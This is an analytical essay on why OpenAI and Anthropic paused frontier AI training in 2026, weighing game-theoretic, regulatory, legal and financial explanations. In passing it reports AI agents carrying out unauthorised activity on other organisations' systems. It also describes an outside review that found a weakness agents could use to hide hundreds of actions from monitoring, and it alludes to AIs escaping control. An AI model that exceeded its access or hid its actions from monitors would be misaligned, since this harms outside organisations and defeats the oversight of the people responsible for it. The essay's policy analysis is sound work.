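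Private risk, the harm a company suffers when its own systems fail, leads it to repair them. A developer whose agents interfere with other organisations' computers can lose customers, face lawsuits and spend months investigating. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). If private risk led a company to pause, the pause should follow the company's own failure and end once the company has dealt with it, whatever its rivals are doing. Both of OpenAI's pauses fit this pattern.

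Anthropic's delay in November fits it less well, because no incident prompted the delay. It is also hard to explain with a simple stag hunt. OpenAI had been training again since 1 October, and the best response to a racing rival is to race if a second racer adds no danger. Anthropic may have hoped that others would follow. It may also have thought that its next model would add to the danger whatever its rivals did. In that case, stopping can be the best choice even against a racing rival, as in the earlier example of two AIs that can each escape control.

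People inside the companies seem to have raised their estimates of the danger. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, says that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release, and that some want to stop training new ones entirely. Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, describes many people becoming far more alarmed over the summer. A higher estimate of the risk makes restraint more attractive in nearly all the game-theoretic models, so this change doesn't help much in choosing between them.

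Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, in which a leader may pause until safety or its rival catches up, is another possible explanation. OpenAI resumed training when it judged that its safeguards were good enough, which resembles safety catching up. But a follower always races in this equilibrium, so the model can explain why both companies held back only if they were level, in which case they should have paused together. Their pauses in August seem to have overlapped, but OpenAI's in September and Anthropic's in November did not.

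The model also treats safety as advancing at a fixed speed outside the firms' control. But OpenAI and Anthropic did safety work themselves during their pauses, which makes a pause more like an investment than a wait. A company might pause for this reason even if it had no rivals.

Pressure from regulators could have the same effect. By August, the White House was planning to vet frontier models before their wide release, and Hassabis had proposed a standards body to test them, as Siegler noted. A company that expected an inspection would have reason to fix problems in its systems first. The timing fits this explanation and private risk equally well, since the incidents that alarmed OpenAI also drew officials' attention.

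A slower race could also save money. According to UA.News, Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that a slowdown would make it easier for investors to see how AI companies will become profitable, because each new model costs more than the last. This is a good reason to welcome a joint slowdown but a less convincing one for stopping alone, since rivals could use the time to win customers. Anthropic also reports moving staff to other work rather than cutting them.

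### What statements and pledges are worth

Statements in favour of slowing down are weaker evidence than pauses. A company that intends to race also gains if its rivals hold back, so it has the same reason as a cautious company to say it is ready to slow down.

In January 2026, Amodei said that he, like Hassabis, would prefer a joint pause, but that "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin*). This remark fits both a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company would break an unenforced agreement even if the others kept it, and a stag hunt in which each would keep the agreement if the others did but doesn't trust them to.

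In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, said he signed partly because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. This aim makes sense in a stag hunt, where each developer has to know that the others are willing to stop and that they know it is willing too. The signatories asked for the ability to slow down later but made no promises about their own companies' pace.

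In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies and coordinating the pace of development. He committed Anthropic to accepting evaluators whether or not others did. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

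Altman responded before anyone had seen whether evaluators would help or harm Anthropic. This counts against the kind of imitation in evolutionary models, in which developers copy strategies that have already succeeded. Matching a rival's cautious move is closer to conditional safety, the strategy of copying what the rival did last, and participants in the AI race experiment also tended to copy their rivals' moves. But ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described putting the agreement into practice as harder than reaching it, and Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

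In September, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, suggested that the industry didn't need a general slowdown, and pointed to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety concerns. His position makes sense if the risks fall mostly on the company that takes them, because each company then has its own reason to be careful, even without an agreement. By contrast, OpenAI, quoted in Mint's *'People must remain in control of future'*, argues that companies need shared standards so that caution doesn't put them "at a competitive disadvantage". A company that worried only about its own losses would have less need for its rivals to follow the same rules.

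In October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, published the results of a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. They found several new weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations had not verified the patches. The review is some progress on outside evaluation, because it shows that a company will sometimes let outsiders in and allow them to publish unwelcome findings. However, a pilot provides less scrutiny than embedded evaluators would, because they would be there continuously.

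OpenAI made a further commitment on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and said that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If so, OpenAI paused in September without the assurance that a developer in a stag hunt needs, unless it thought the danger was great enough to justify stopping even with only a small chance that others would too.

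As a first step, OpenAI decided to publish its progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a language model predicts text, although the figures are commercially sensitive. This is stronger evidence than a general statement because it gives rivals useful information. It is also relevant to Fudenberg and Koh's finding that pacing is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden. However, Pachocki acknowledges that laboratories calculate perplexity differently. Rivals could therefore see how quickly OpenAI is advancing, but could not easily tell whether it is ahead of them.

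### Accords and laws

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House that covers internal controls and outside auditors. It has no legal force. By the end of November, eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, Ya Libnan reported no new laws and no real enforcement. Such an agreement would change nothing in a prisoner's dilemma, because breaking it carries no penalty, but it could help in a stag hunt if the auditors' reports gave each company evidence about the others.

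In a second essay on 30 November, Amodei called for legislation requiring risk assessments, independent audits and embedded evaluators, and suggested that the government should be able to block training or releases. He also proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable new model to develop the next one. OpenAI's post on the same day did not specify what role the government should have or what should happen to a company that broke the rules.

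A company has good reason to ask for a law that binds everybody if it is trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but also if it wants to keep out competitors. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups. The economist Alex Tabarrok disagrees, arguing that capture usually happens slowly and in private, whereas the debate about AI rules is public and most people are wary of the industry.

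The plan's details help somewhat in judging between these motives. Audits are a fixed cost, so they would burden small companies more, as Sacks says. The waiting period would mainly slow the leaders, since they build most of the models it would cover. A company that only wanted protection from newcomers would have little reason to propose a waiting period, unless it expected the wait to hurt its closest rival more. Amodei says the rules should apply only to companies at or near the frontier but leaves regulators to decide where to draw that line, and much of the effect on start-ups would depend on their decision.

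Companies that supply AI developers have different interests from the developers themselves. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, rejected the view that the industry needs to slow down. UA.News points out that Nvidia would get fewer orders if there were fewer new AI models. The model of computing prices by Jensen and colleagues leaves out this motive.

Existing law could explain a little of the companies' caution. In August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to 3 per cent of their annual worldwide turnover (about 11 days' worth) or €15 million, whichever is higher. The threat of such a fine might justify a short pause for safety work, but it would hardly matter to a company that expected to win an enormous prize by racing. New York's RAISE Act, which places safety duties on frontier developers, does not take effect until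 January 2027, so it could have influenced the pauses of 2026 only if companies were preparing for it.

Law can also hinder restraint, because a court might treat an agreement among competitors to slow down as an illegal cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be lawful. The companies may be pausing separately partly because they aren't sure a joint pause is legal, so their separate pauses don't show that they would reject a binding agreement.

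American rules would not bind developers in China. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that a slowdown could last only if both countries took part, and describes Anthropic's stance on safety as part of a strategy to strengthen its market position. Epoch AI's average figures put American companies about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so a six-week delay by all the American companies would use up about a fifth of their lead. They could therefore pause briefly and stay ahead of Chinese developers. A six-week delay by one company alone would do much more damage to its position against American rivals, because the leads between them are measured in weeks.

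### Data that would separate the explanations

Two companies announced four pauses in about four months, which is too few to choose between the models. Companies also decide what to make public, so outsiders would not know about a quiet pause, or about continued racing behind an announced one. The explanations do lead to different expectations about future pauses:

| Reason for pausing | What to expect |
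|---|---|
| Fear of harm to the company itself | Pauses follow the company's own failures and end after repairs, whatever rivals do |
| A leader waiting for safety or a rival to catch up | Companies that are clearly behind don't pause |
| Willingness to stop if others do | Companies slow down after reliable news that rivals have slowed, and resume when rivals resume |
| Pressure from regulators or customers | Pauses come before inspections, new laws or large contracts |
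| Saving money | Total spending on computing falls, with no matching increase in safety work |

The most useful data would be weekly records of how much computing power each company devotes to improving its models and how much to safety. Researchers could use them to check whether one company's pause changes the behaviour of a rival that has had no incident of its own. Simultaneous pauses are poor evidence of cooperation when both companies have just had similar failures. Researchers would also need dated records of what executives believed about their rivals when they made each decision, because a company can respond only to a pause it knows about. Embedded evaluators could collect both kinds of record and report the patterns without publishing commercial secrets.

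Anthropic's delay offers an early chance to observe how competition affects a developer's decisions. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if progress on security is still unsatisfactory in January. If Anthropic restarted on time with its security work unfinished, just after a rival had released a stronger model, competition would be the most likely reason. If it waited while rivals moved ahead, it would most plausibly be because it feared harm from its own model or was under pressure from regulators or customers.
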